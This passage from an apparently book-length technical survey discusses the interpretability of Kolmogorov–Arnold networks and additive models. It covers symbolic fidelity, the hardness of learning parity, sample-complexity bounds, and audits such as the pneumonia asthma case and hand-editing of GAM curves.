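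They also propose S2KAN, a network that looks for named functions during training instead of afterwards. Each edge starts as a sum of many candidates, including named functions, waves of several frequencies and an ordinary spline. Every candidate has a gate that training can close. The training objective adds a penalty for each adjustable number still in use, so a spline, which has many coefficients, stays only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh its penalty.

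The table gives median results on four real datasets. R² is the share of variation in the outcome that the model explains on new data, and fidelity is for a single named function (J = 1) with ε = 0.1:

| Prediction task | R², KAN / S2KAN | Curves in use, KAN / S2KAN | Fidelity, KAN / S2KAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of an aircraft wing section | 0.911 / 0.912 | 30 / 26 | 14% / 33% |
| Strength of concrete | 0.915 / 0.894 | 448 / 61 | 26% / 82% |
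| Output of a power plant | 0.932 / 0.937 | 25 / 16 | 13% / 50% |
| Critical temperature of superconductors | 0.696 / 0.682 | 30 / 16 | 3% / 25% |

The standard procedure replaces each curve with one named function from a list. In the standard KANs, at least 74% of the active curves had no close match in that list. S2KAN does much better, but the measure may favor it because the functions used for scoring overlap with those it trains on. The standard KANs also kept all their curves, so ordinary pruning might have narrowed the difference in size between them and S2KAN.

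Better fidelity can reduce accuracy. Bagrow and Bongard trained standard KANs and S2KANs on ten known formulas in three shapes each. The standard KANs fitted 29 of the 30 cases to within 1% of the outcome's standard deviation, while the S2KANs fitted only 23. But most of the accurate standard KANs had not found the underlying formula. On sin(x)/x, for example, a standard KAN predicted well with a fidelity of 0%, while an S2KAN found the sine and the reciprocal.

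The S2KANs' predictions were also more plausible on the concrete data. Concrete generally gets stronger as it cures, yet the typical standard KAN predicted that strength would at some point fall by more than 1 megapascal for 63.5% of recipes. The typical S2KAN did so for 8.8%, though its predictions were slightly less accurate overall. Bagrow and Bongard found this fault by varying the concrete's age and observing how the prediction changed, which an auditor could do with any model.

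Symbolic fidelity describes individual curves, and Bagrow and Bongard stress that a network with perfect fidelity can still have an unwieldy overall formula. In one example, they traced the effect of age on the predicted strength of one concrete recipe through an S2KAN. The most important hidden node led to an output curve made of a straight line and two waves, but the waves only bend the line over the values that reach the curve, and predicted strength does not go up and down with age. The node accounted for 14.2 of the 24.7 megapascals that the model predicted the concrete would gain between day 3 and day 365, so a reader who understood all of this could explain only a little over half of the age effect for that recipe.

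KANs become harder to interpret as they grow. Erdmann, Mausolf and Späh (2024), in *KAN we improve on HEP classification tasks?*, used KANs to separate two kinds of particle collision from 22 measurements. The theorem's shape for 22 inputs has 45 hidden nodes and 1,035 curves, which they found hard for a person to interpret. They also trained a narrower, deeper KAN with the shape [22, 10, 5, 2, 1]. It has only 282 curves, but these form 2,200 routes from an input to the output. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, say that a deep KAN can be as opaque as an MLP when written out in full.

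### When the curves of a KAN are unique

In an additive model, centering the curves removes the harmless ambiguity about where zero lies. Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, show that this is not enough for a KAN. They consider sums of units of the form

g(ψ1(x1) + … + ψd(xd))

and center all the inner curves ψ and the outer curve g. One can still multiply every inner curve by any nonzero number a and have g undo it, which changes neither the function nor the centering. The stretched network in the worked example uses this freedom with a = 2, along with a shift that centering would remove.

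Because the number a can be negative, an auditor cannot tell from an inner curve alone whether an input raises or lowers the score. If the inner curve for age rises, older applicants get higher scores when the outer curve also rises, and lower scores when it falls. Setting a = −1 turns a rising age curve into a falling one without changing any applicant's score.

Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove that scale and sign are the only freedom left in a single unit if at least two of its inner curves are not constant and its outer curve is continuous and always rises or always falls. If two such units compute the same function, the total in one must be some function h of the total in the other, because the outer curves are reversible. Both totals are sums of separate contributions, so h(s + t) must be a function of s plus a function of t. A square can't be split this way, because (s + t)² contains the product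 2st. Among continuous functions, only straight lines split this way, and they can only stretch, flip and shift the curves. If the user also fixes the overall size of the inner curves, only the sign remains undetermined.

The function exp(sin(πx) + y²) meets these conditions, so every KAN that represents it with one suitable hidden unit must learn a stretched or shifted sine and parabola. With only one input, uniqueness fails because the inner curve can be bent in any reversible way and the outer curve can undo it. Uniqueness can also fail with two or more units. If both outer curves are straight lines, each input's effect can be divided between the units in any proportion. Another example is xy, which can be written as a difference of squares in different ways. The outer curves are then parabolas, which do not meet the condition on the outer curve. Whether there are useful conditions for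 several units is an open question.

As a result, a KAN's predictions can converge to the truth as the data grow without its curves ever converging. An auditor comparing two versions of a model should first put the curves in a standard form, but no such form is known for most KANs. The theorem also assumes that the two units agree for every combination of inputs. When inputs are closely related in the data, concurvity adds the same uncertainty as in additive models.

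Different random seeds can also lead to different explanations. *KAN 2.0* gives the example of relativistic mass, which depends on velocity through a quantity γ. The network was given γ as an extra input, along with β, the ratio of the velocity to the speed of light. One training run used γ and needed two curves. Another run, with only the seed changed, used β as well and needed three. The second run's error was small but about a hundred times larger than the first's. At low speeds γ is close to 1 + β²/2, so one input can partly replace the other.

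### Are KANs a different kind of network?

A common objection is that a KAN is only an MLP with splines for its fixed curves. The formula for an edge supports this. Leaving aside the smooth extra term, the total at a node is

Σ ci,m Bm(xi), summed over all inputs i and bumps m

The bumps are fixed and only the weights c change. A KAN layer with 22 inputs and eight bumps per edge therefore turns the inputs into 176 numbers by fixed rules and then takes weighted sums of them, as an MLP does. Liu and colleagues call it a reasonable criticism that KANs and MLPs can each be rewritten as the other. Some newer designs are even closer to MLPs. In the network that Faroughi and colleagues propose, each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies one named function to it, so the network is essentially an MLP with activation functions chosen from a list.

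Liu and colleagues argue that the arrangement still matters in practice. A KAN usually needs far fewer nodes, so the whole network can be drawn. The user can refine the splines without starting again. Changing the height of one bump affects only the nearby part of the curve, so new data need not disturb what the network has learned elsewhere. Liu and colleagues showed this by training networks on five peaks of a curve, one after another. A KAN kept the earlier peaks, while an MLP lost them. A deeper KAN lost part of this ability.

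KANs are most accurate on smooth mathematical functions. Liu and colleagues found them more accurate than MLPs with the same number of parameters on 15 special functions from physics, but about equal on a set of physics formulas. Results on other tasks depend on what the comparison holds fixed. Among networks with about the same number of parameters, a KAN reproduced a photograph much better than an ordinary MLP but only slightly better than an MLP with sine waves as its fixed curves, which trained in less than a quarter of the time. On handwritten digits, a KAN recognized 98.2% after 436 seconds of training, and an MLP with the same number of nodes recognized 97.9% after 8 seconds. On one equation from physics, the KAN's error was about 40 times smaller than the MLP's after the same number of training steps. When the MLP had ten times as many steps, which took 1.7 times as long as training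 the KAN, its error was about nine times smaller than the KAN's.

Tests by other researchers have been less favorable. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Applied to Materials Property Prediction* (Jacobs, Schultz and Morgan, 2026) compared KANs with random forests on 33 properties of materials. KANs in the shape that the theorem prescribes were worse in about 35% of cases, equal in 60% and better in 5%. Adjusting the shape often lowered their error by 10% to 20%, which made them about as good as random forests. These results may overstate the accuracy of KANs, because some KAN runs were unstable and Jacobs and colleagues left out results far from the average.

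The most practical use of a KAN's formulas so far is predicting how much more brittle the steel in a nuclear reactor vessel becomes under radiation. Engineers use hand-built equations for this. KANs with fewer than 50 parameters, and the formulas extracted from them, predicted about as well as these equations and required almost no knowledge of the physics.

In the particle-collision study, Erdmann and colleagues did not find that KANs used parameters more efficiently than MLPs. The simplest KAN they trained has a single layer, so it is a generalized additive model with one curve per measurement. It classified 81.5% of collisions correctly, about 1.5 percentage points less than the KANs with two and four layers. A single diagram of its 22 curves shows the whole model.

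## What these forms cannot express cheaply or learn reliably

A single layer of 22 curves did nearly as well as deeper KANs on the particle collision data because those data happen to suit a sum of curves. Many functions have no short decomposition of that kind, and others have one that training rarely finds. Both problems arise with parity, even though anyone can compute it by counting.

### Parity and the cost of adding terms

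The parity function outputs 1 if a list of bits has an even number of ones and −1 if it has an odd number, so changing any one bit flips the output. If the list has d independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, someone who knows all but one of them still cannot predict the output, because the missing bit makes 1 and −1 equally likely.

Parity's average output given any d − 1 of its d bits is 0. Its functional ANOVA therefore has a mean of 0, and every term is 0 except the last, which contains all d inputs and is parity itself. The best approximation built from terms of fewer than d inputs is the constant 0, which explains none of the variation. With three or more bits, an EBM with pairs would have flat curves and blank heat maps, and would predict no better than a coin toss even with unlimited training data.

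Adding larger terms soon defeats the purpose of the form. With 30 inputs, each divided into ten intervals, the numbers are:

| Inputs per term | Number of possible terms | Step heights to read in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300 |
| 2 | 435 | 43,500 |
| 3 | 4,060 | about 4 million |
| 4 | 27,405 | about 274 million |

The nested form expresses parity at once:

cos(π(x1 + x2 + … + xd))

The cosine of π times the sum of the relevant bits is 1 when the sum is even and −1 when it is odd. For 30 bits, computing parity this way takes 30 straight lines and one cosine wave, and the lines for any irrelevant bits are flat. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that parity depends only on this sum. An ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer can therefore also compute it exactly, using one more hidden unit than there are relevant bits.

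### Finding the relevant bits

Now suppose the output is the parity of some unknown subset of the bits. We can find the subset from a few examples with simple algebra. With three bits, let s1, s2 and s3 each be 1 if the corresponding bit is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. If the input 110 gives "odd", then s1 + s2 is odd. If 011 gives "odd", then s2 + s3 is odd. If 111 gives "even", then s1 + s2 + s3 is even. The first and third facts together imply that s3 is 1, so s2 is 0 by the second fact and s1 is 1 by the first. For d bits, a number of examples proportional to d is enough, provided none of the outputs is wrong.

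Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, estimates at each step how a small change to each parameter would affect the average error, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Theorists model this as a statistical-query learner, which can query averages over the data, each accurate to within some tolerance τ, but has no access to individual examples. In the 1990s Michael Kearns proved that such a learner cannot efficiently find an unknown parity.

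The reason is that two parities on different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains that of the 2^d possible parities on d bits, one bounded query can correlate noticeably with at most about 1/τ², where τ is the tolerance. For all the others, the answer is the same to within τ. If τ is 0.01, a query tests at most about 10,000 subsets. Thirty bits have about a billion subsets, so the search may take roughly 100,000 queries. With 60 bits, it may take about 100 trillion.

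This argument does not depend on the architecture, so it also applies to a KAN trained on average gradients of limited precision. One setting of the KAN's curves gives the cosine formula, but that does not mean training will find it.

Parities are easier to learn when they depend on fewer bits. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), statistical-query learners cannot do much better than trying every subset of the right size, but there are only 4,060 ways to choose three bits out of 30. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that gradient descent can learn the parity of k bits out of d from about d^(k−1) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 30 bits, that is about 900 examples if k is 3 and 24 million if k is 6.

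Interaction searches that build up from smaller terms have trouble even with a parity of three bits (k = 3). No pair of bits reduces the remaining error, so a method such as FAST has no basis for choosing which triple to try.

### Starting points and flat regions

Kearns's theorem shows that every such learner fails on some parities, but not which ones. If all the bits are relevant, there is only one candidate, so no search is needed. Ordinary networks still fail on this case, and Shoshani and Shamir explain why. They study one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with normally distributed starting weights, trained by gradient descent with a little random noise and a simple loss that rewards correlation with the target. For any particular parity of enough bits, the number of steps needed for meaningful progress grows exponentially with the number of relevant bits, because the gradient at a random starting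 point contains almost no information about the target. With 100 relevant bits, the squared correlation between the parity and the on-off pattern of a randomly weighted unit averages less than 10⁻¹⁰.

Different initial weights can remove the difficulty. Abbe and colleagues start every hidden weight at 1 or −1. If the bits are also coded as 1 and −1, parity is their product, and each hidden unit adds up the bits after changing the signs of some of them. Those changes may flip the parity but cannot obscure it, and its correlation with a unit's output shrinks only like 1/√d. Training then succeeds in a number of steps that grows polynomially with d, and it still succeeds if the initial weights are perturbed by up to a constant divided by d. With normally distributed initial weights, the same network with the same loss does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps.

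A training run can fail without getting stuck in a bad local minimum, an imperfect solution that no small change can improve. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen et al., 2026) shows this for tree tensor networks, which pass the inputs up a tree of small adjustable tables that combine them by multiplication and addition. These networks can express parity and many other logical formulas. For every target that such a network can express, each local minimum is a perfect solution, provided the parameters are no larger than they need to be. Furman and colleagues checked this theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

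Training can stall in an almost flat region, where a direction that reduces the error exists but is very hard to detect. For parity on n bits, the error near a half-learned solution falls no faster than roughly the (n/2)th power of the distance moved. With 30 bits, a move of 0.1 would reduce the error by an amount on the order of 10⁻¹⁵. An analyst therefore cannot conclude from such a stall that the target has no short formula.

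### How much data each form needs

Most practical targets are smoother and kinder than parity, and for them the choice of form mainly affects how much data one needs. Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, worked out the best achievable rate when nothing is known about a function except its smoothness. If it has d inputs and p derivatives, the typical error with n examples shrinks like

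n^(−p/(2p + d))

More inputs make the exponent in the convergence rate smaller, so extra data helps less. This is the statistical side of the curse of dimensionality. Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, proved that an additive model avoids it. Under mild conditions, spline estimates of the curves converge at the same rate for any number of inputs as for one.

*Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models* also suggests a general rule of thumb, that the d in the rate should be the largest number of inputs in any one term. For functions with two derivatives, the rule gives these figures:

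| Assumed form | d in the formula | Growth in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of curves, any number of inputs | 1 | 5.7 times |
| Curves and pairs | 2 | 8 times |
| Terms of up to three inputs | 3 | 11 times |
| No structure, 10 inputs | 10 | 128 times |
| No structure, 30 inputs | 30 | about 131,000 times |

The rates leave out constant factors, so an additive model with 30 curves still needs more data than one with three.

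An additive model with an unknown outer curve can still be estimated at a one-dimensional rate. Horowitz and Mammen (2007), in *Rate-Optimal Estimation for a General Class of Nonparametric Regression Models*, showed this for a broader class of models built from a finite number of one-variable transformations.

Liu, Chatzi and Lai extend this to sums of several nested units. If the target has such a form, with a fixed number of units whose curves have r derivatives, the mean squared error of the best-fitting KAN shrinks like

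(log n / n)^(2r/(2r + 1))

whatever the number of inputs. No method can improve on this for the whole class, except perhaps by removing the logarithm. In their simulations the KAN kept its rate as they added inputs, while two methods that assumed no structure became slower.

They stress that the assumption about the target, not the architecture alone, removes the dimension d from the exponent. The constant can still depend on d, so a rate without d in the exponent does not guarantee small errors. If some nodes multiply their inputs, as in *KAN 2.0*, the bound grows by a factor of up to M^(2(d−1)), where M limits the size of the inner curves. With ten inputs and M equal to 2, that factor is about 260,000. This is an upper limit, and real errors may be much smaller.

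These results also concern how many examples are needed if one can find the KAN that fits the data best. They don't account for the computation needed to find it. In the parity problem, a few dozen examples determine the answer, but gradient descent still cannot find it.

### Functions built from small parts

Additive models and single nested units are special cases of a much broader idea. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function compositionally sparse if it can be built from simple parts, each with only a few inputs, and if the number of parts grows no faster than a polynomial in the total number of inputs. The parts can feed into one another in any number of stages. For example, the parity of d bits can be computed with d − 1 parts that take two inputs each. The first part combines two bits, and each later part combines the previous result with the next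 bit.

Hrushikesh Mhaskar and Tomaso Poggio developed the mathematics of such functions about eight years before KANs. Suppose that a target combines its inputs in pairs up a binary tree, and that each two-input part has n derivatives. A network with connections that match the tree needs about

(d − 1) · ε^(−2/n)

units to bring the error below ε. Without any structure, the number is about ε^(−d/n). For 30 inputs, two derivatives and an error of 0.1, that is 290 units against 10¹⁵, again leaving out constants. The 2 in the exponent is the number of inputs to each part. Huang, Rosasco and Fiorito (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, prove comparable results for networks that limit the overall size of the weights instead of their number.

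Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, because a computer calculates with logic gates that have a few inputs each. They conclude that all current learning problems very likely have this property, and they use it to explain why deep networks succeed.

The same theorem is discouraging for someone who wants to read a model. A large language model is a function that a computer can evaluate, and a list of its billions of two-input operations satisfies the definition.

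The property does not guarantee learning either. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich and colleagues showing that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every small logic circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. This is a stronger barrier than the one for parity, which is hard to learn with gradient methods but easy with algebra.

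The problem can become manageable if the training data include the result of every intermediate step, because the learner then has to learn only the small parts. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the running parities are odd, odd, even and odd. Each step combines the previous parity with the next bit, and four examples, one for each combination of inputs, determine that rule completely. Danhofer and colleagues compare this to training a language model on text that spells out its reasoning.

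Some target functions contain simple terms that help a network learn the more complex ones. The function x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, with bits coded as 1 and −1, is an example called a "staircase". Its first term is the effect of a single input, and each later term adds one input to a product that the network has already found. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues showed in 2021 that layer-by-layer training on specialized networks learns such functions in polynomial time. The last term alone would be a parity of three bits, with no simpler terms to guide learning.

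### A worst-case bound for KANs

When Liu and colleagues introduced KANs, they claimed that these models beat the curse of dimensionality if the target is a nested sum of smooth curves. In their analysis, the error of a KAN with splines of degree k and G intervals per curve shrinks like G^(−(k+1)), regardless of the number of inputs. With the usual cubic splines, doubling the number of intervals divides the error by 16. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* points out that the constant multiplying this rate depends on how one writes the target, and so may depend on the number of inputs.

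Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, drop the assumption and consider all functions on the unit cube whose values and derivatives up to order n lie between −1 and 1. They prove that, for any error tolerance below a fixed threshold, the number of coefficients a spline KAN needs to approximate every one of these functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, however many layers the network has.

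The proof uses a grid of N^d points in the cube, with N positions along each input. At each point, a function may have a small bump or stay flat, and every pattern of bumps is a function in the class. If an architecture can approximate every pattern to within a third of a bump's height, its outputs must separate the bumps from the flat points in each one. By a standard result, an ordinary network with P parameters whose units are ReLUs raised to a fixed power can do this for at most about P² points, so it needs at least about N^(d/2) parameters.

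Ni and colleagues extend the result to KANs by using the fact that every spline is a sum of shifted copies of such units. An ordinary network with at most about P² parameters can therefore reproduce a KAN with P coefficients exactly, so the KAN needs at least about N^(d/4) coefficients. Even with two positions per input, this minimum doubles with every four inputs added.

The true requirement is probably higher, since the two squarings make the bound loose. The best known construction for KANs needs roughly the square of the number in the general form of the bound. The theorem also doesn't cover KANs that have multiplying nodes, curves other than splines, or even the extra smooth term that standard software adds to every edge. Above all, it concerns the worst function in a very large class. MLPs face the same kind of limit, and the proof gives no reason to think that a typical scientific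 formula is hard for a KAN. Vitushkin's older theorem showed that some functions have no exact smooth decomposition, and this one shows that even approximate decompositions can be impractically large.

### KANs and MLPs on the same targets

If the target's structure explains the favorable rate, an MLP should benefit from it too. Ni and colleagues took four of the functions that Liu and colleagues had used to show that KANs improve faster than MLPs, including one with 100 inputs. They built a KAN for each function by hand from its known formula, then converted it algebraically into an MLP with cubed ReLU units. Each MLP computes the same function as its KAN, with the same error, although it has more parameters if one counts the zeros in its weight matrices. So MLPs can represent these functions accurately, and those in the original comparison did worse because of their size, their type of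 unit or their training.

In a second experiment, Ni and colleagues varied the structure of the target. Each target was a sum of ridge functions, which apply one curve to a weighted sum of s inputs. With s = 1 the target is additive, and with larger s the inputs interact. They used four kinds of curve and up to 64 inputs, and trained KANs and MLPs of many sizes in 174,960 runs. KANs had a strong advantage on additive targets with every kind of curve. When the curve was a square and the target had 16 inputs, this advantage shrank sharply once each weighted sum included two or more inputs. MLPs then usually did better at the smallest parameter counts, while KANs did better in every case at the largest, 100,000 parameters.

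The MLP's fixed curve also mattered. When the target was made of sine waves, MLPs could use sine units. When MLPs did not have that option, KANs had the lower error in 20 of 24 cases with 10,000 parameters. On some of the sine targets with 64 inputs, neither kind of network learned anything useful.

Like parity, a sum of 64 sine waves in 64 inputs is easy for a suitable network to express but hard for it to learn. Ni and colleagues used an MLP with 64 sine units, which can represent the sum exactly, and with the right weights its mean squared error was about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Training the same network from a random start, with one input per wave, left an error of 0.54, on a scale where always predicting the average scores 1. When they supplied only the directions, meaning which inputs each wave depends on and in what proportion, and trained the rest, the error fell to about 9 × 10⁻⁶, so the hard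 part was finding the inputs. A KAN starts with a separate curve for every input, so for additive targets its layout already supplies these directions.

The last experiment removed structure altogether. Ni and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, once with the true labels and once with labels drawn at random. Random labels follow no rule, so a network can fit them only by memorizing. The table shows accuracy on new images for the true labels and on the training images for the random ones, where guessing would score about 10%:

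| Parameters, at most | True labels, MLP / KAN | Random labels, MLP / KAN |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 87.5% / 54.8% | 11.7% / 12.3% |
| 20,000 | 94.9% / 89.6% | 18.2% / 13.4% |
| 100,000 | 98.0% / 96.0% | 47.6% / 16.9% |
| 500,000 | 98.6% / 97.3% | 100.0% / 19.4% |

The bottom row exaggerates the difference because the largest KAN tested had fewer than 200,000 coefficients. The row above it is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still wide. Difficulty memorizing noise is not a defect in itself, but together with the lower accuracy on true labels, it suggests that KANs use their parameters poorly when single inputs, here individual pixels, mean little on their own.

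Other comparisons are consistent with this. Ni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Runpeng Yu and colleagues, which compared KANs and MLPs with matched parameters and computation and found that MLPs usually performed better, except at representing symbolic formulas. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* lists many favorable results for KANs, especially on equations from physics, but adds that studies designed to be fair often contradict one another, partly because the best type of edge function varies with the equation.

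### What theory guarantees about training KANs

A network that fits its training data may still do badly on new cases. Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Generalization Bounds and Model Complexity for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, bound the gap between a KAN's errors on new data and on training data. The bound depends on the total size of the spline coefficients and the product of the layers' maximum steepness, but only logarithmically on the number of nodes. If each of three layers can magnify a change in its input tenfold, that product is 1,000. A KAN with many gentle curves can therefore have a better guarantee than one with a few abrupt curves, and curves as abrupt as those in Kolmogorov's construction would make the bound useless. In experiments, the paper's complexity measure closely tracked the actual gap.

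That bound applies to any KAN, whether or not training would find it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, analyze gradient descent on KANs with one hidden layer that classify cases into two groups. They assume that moving the parameters one unit in some direction from their random starting point would, to a first approximation, improve the score of every training example by at least some margin γ. The training loss after T steps is then at most about 1/(γ²T), and the expected loss on new cases is about 1/(γ⁴n) with n training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and the step size. The number of hidden nodes needs to grow only with a power of log n.

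Halving the margin γ multiplies the data required by 16. Wang and colleagues measured the margin on artificial data, including a checkerboard pattern whose label is the parity of the signs of several inputs. With 512 hidden nodes, the KAN's margin was 0.054, compared with 0.011 for a ReLU network of the same size. The larger margin is encouraging for KANs, but it still makes 1/γ⁴ about 120,000, so the bound is of little use without well over 100,000 examples. For parities of many bits, the margin presumably shrinks very fast, because a guarantee with a large margin would conflict with the hardness results.

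The networks this proof covers would also be hard to read, because their parameters stay close to their random starting values. If Λ is the distance from the start to a good solution, the theorem requires at least about Λ⁶ hidden nodes, and the parameters move by at most 3Λ in total. With Λ equal to 10, that means a million nodes, and the coefficients of a typical node together move by about 0.03, although each coefficient started at a random value of typical size 1. Such a KAN would predict well, but nearly all its curves would keep roughly their random starting shapes. The theorem does not cover the small, pruned KANs that people read, whose curves change much more during training.

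### Readable models of something else

Under Stone's 1985 theorem, the fitted curves also converge when the target is not additive, but to its closest additive approximation. More data only makes the estimate of that approximation more precise. For parity on fair bits, the closest additive approximation is the constant 0.

For a less artificial case with the same structure, suppose a lender's model refuses applicants who live in one of two regions and work for an employer in the other. Half of all applicants live in the north, half work in the north, and the two are independent. The refusal rate is then 50% whichever region an applicant lives or works in. An auditor who fits a sum of curves, one for each input, gets two flat curves and may report that neither the home region nor the employer's region matters, yet changing only an applicant's home region would always reverse the decision.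 Adding a term for the pair of inputs reveals the rule completely. Pair terms would also miss a similar rule based on the parity of three inputs.

The auditor cannot be misled in this way if the lender's own model is a sum of curves, although the lender then loses accuracy wherever the curves miss an interaction. A KAN that the auditor fits to the decisions and prunes to a few curves can mislead in the same way when the lender's model has no short nested form.

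An auditor who can query the lender's model can measure the mismatch by comparing the two sets of outputs on new cases. In the example, the curves explain none of the variation, which would be hard to overlook. But even a high score can leave room for serious mismatches. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants, and the simple version reverses its decision for one applicant in 400 and matches it for the rest. The simple version still explains 99% of the variation in the decisions. Among a million applicants, the remaining 1% corresponds to 2,500 people with reversed decisions, and they may all belong to the group the auditor was asked to protect.

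How well an additive function matches parity also depends on the records used to compare them. If no record contains more than one 1, parity equals 1 − 2(x1 + … + xd), which is additive and easy to learn and read. For a record with two 1s, that formula gives −3, but the correct value is 1.

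## What additive models have revealed and hidden in audits

When a deployed model is a sum of curves, an auditor can inspect the model itself instead of an approximation to it. The best-known fault found this way is in a model of deaths from pneumonia. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and recognizing this as a fault took both the graph and the knowledge that asthma is dangerous for a person with pneumonia.

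### The asthma curve

In the mid-1990s, a US project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the researchers still decided not to try the networks on patients because a less accurate program that learned if-then rules had found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

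The rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. But the model was meant to help decide which patients to admit, and a hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they could not tell what else in the networks needed correcting, so they chose logistic regression.

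Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model built from boosted trees. They used 46 inputs and 14,199 patients from the original project, 11% of whom had died. The model had 46 curves and ten heat maps, and its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. On the same data, the neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02. The graph for asthma again showed lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project had missed the last two. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk, suggests that the neural network had also learned the chest pain pattern, but nobody knew because the rule-learning program had produced no such rule.

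Ordinary testing could not have caught any of this. The patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so a model that predicts low risk for asthma patients is accurate on them, and correcting it lowers its measured accuracy. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. It needs repair only if doctors will use it to choose treatment. An auditor therefore has to know what a model will be used for before calling a curve faulty.

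Other curves reflected how hospitals had kept their records. Staff had entered a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients to mean that it was normal or had not been measured. The data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, but the graph still shows a line across that range. Caruana and colleagues recommend printing the number of patients under each part of a curve, which would warn readers that there is no data behind this part.

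Some features of the curves remain unexplained, such as the jumps in the risk from age at about 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and the second might come from doctors treating very old patients differently, or from chance. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting such details as causal, since adding or removing an input and retraining would change the other curves.

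Size also limits what an audit can find. Their second model, which used 3,956 inputs to predict which patients would return to a hospital within 30 days, had over 4,000 terms. Nobody can carefully inspect that many graphs, so they ranked the terms by how much each one raised a single patient's risk. For one high-risk patient, the top terms were mostly counts of recent hospital stays. This ranking explains one prediction well, but it would not show a dangerous term that affects other patients.

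### Repairing a model by hand

Caruana and colleagues describe fixing the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Setting it to zero still understates the risk, and the modeler can't estimate the right increase from the data because so few of the asthma patients went without intensive care. A patient with asthma may also still get a low risk score because of a related input, such as chronic lung disease, unless the modeler changes that input's term too.

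Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a program called GAM Changer that lets people without programming skills make such edits. The user selects part of a curve and flattens it, draws a straight line through it, or forces it to rise or fall steadily. Two physicians on the team used it on the pneumonia model and on a model trained on 26,564 children to predict which ones would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some of their edits were:

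| Model and input | Pattern before the edit | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, asthma | Lower risk | No effect |
| Pneumonia, age | Sudden rise at 87 | Straight line from 81 to 87 |
| Pneumonia, age | Sharp fall after 100 | Same risk as slightly younger patients |
| Sepsis, temperature | Peak near 96°F | Straight line from 95 to 96.5°F |
| Sepsis, systolic blood pressure | Risk falls again at very low pressures | Risk stays at its level for 15 below normal |

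These edits reflect values as well as medical knowledge. Very low blood pressure readings are often measurement errors, but the last edit makes the model treat them as dangerous. The physician accepted more false alarms because missing a case of sepsis is worse. Wang and colleagues note that they would favor fewer false alarms in screening for prostate cancer, where false alarms do more harm.

An edit to an additive model can matter to a few patients but barely change overall accuracy. In one case, raising the predicted risk for people over 100 affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program and produced two new false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer. Someone checking for a harmful edit should therefore compare predictions for the patients it affects.

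Experts can also agree about a pattern and disagree about what to do with it. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a model of loan repayment. The model predicted that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little. Five of the seven found this plausible, since people without debt often have no credit history. Two of the five raised the score for these applicants anyway, one because they thought applicants should not be penalized for having no debt. A third refused to change the curve without advice from a finance expert, and a fourth kept the trend but smoothed it.

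One participant worried that GAM Changer would let anyone add whatever relationship they liked to a model. The tool records every edit with a date and a comment from the editor, which the same participant thought would help auditors. Wang and colleagues concede that neither this record nor the live accuracy figures would stop someone from introducing bias on purpose. They leave measuring effects on real patients and borrowers to later work.

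### Equally accurate curves that disagree

Many people fit additive models to check their data for bias or errors, but what they find can depend on the choice of algorithm. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) fitted additive models to ten datasets with several algorithms. The best four had nearly equal average accuracy but often produced different curves.

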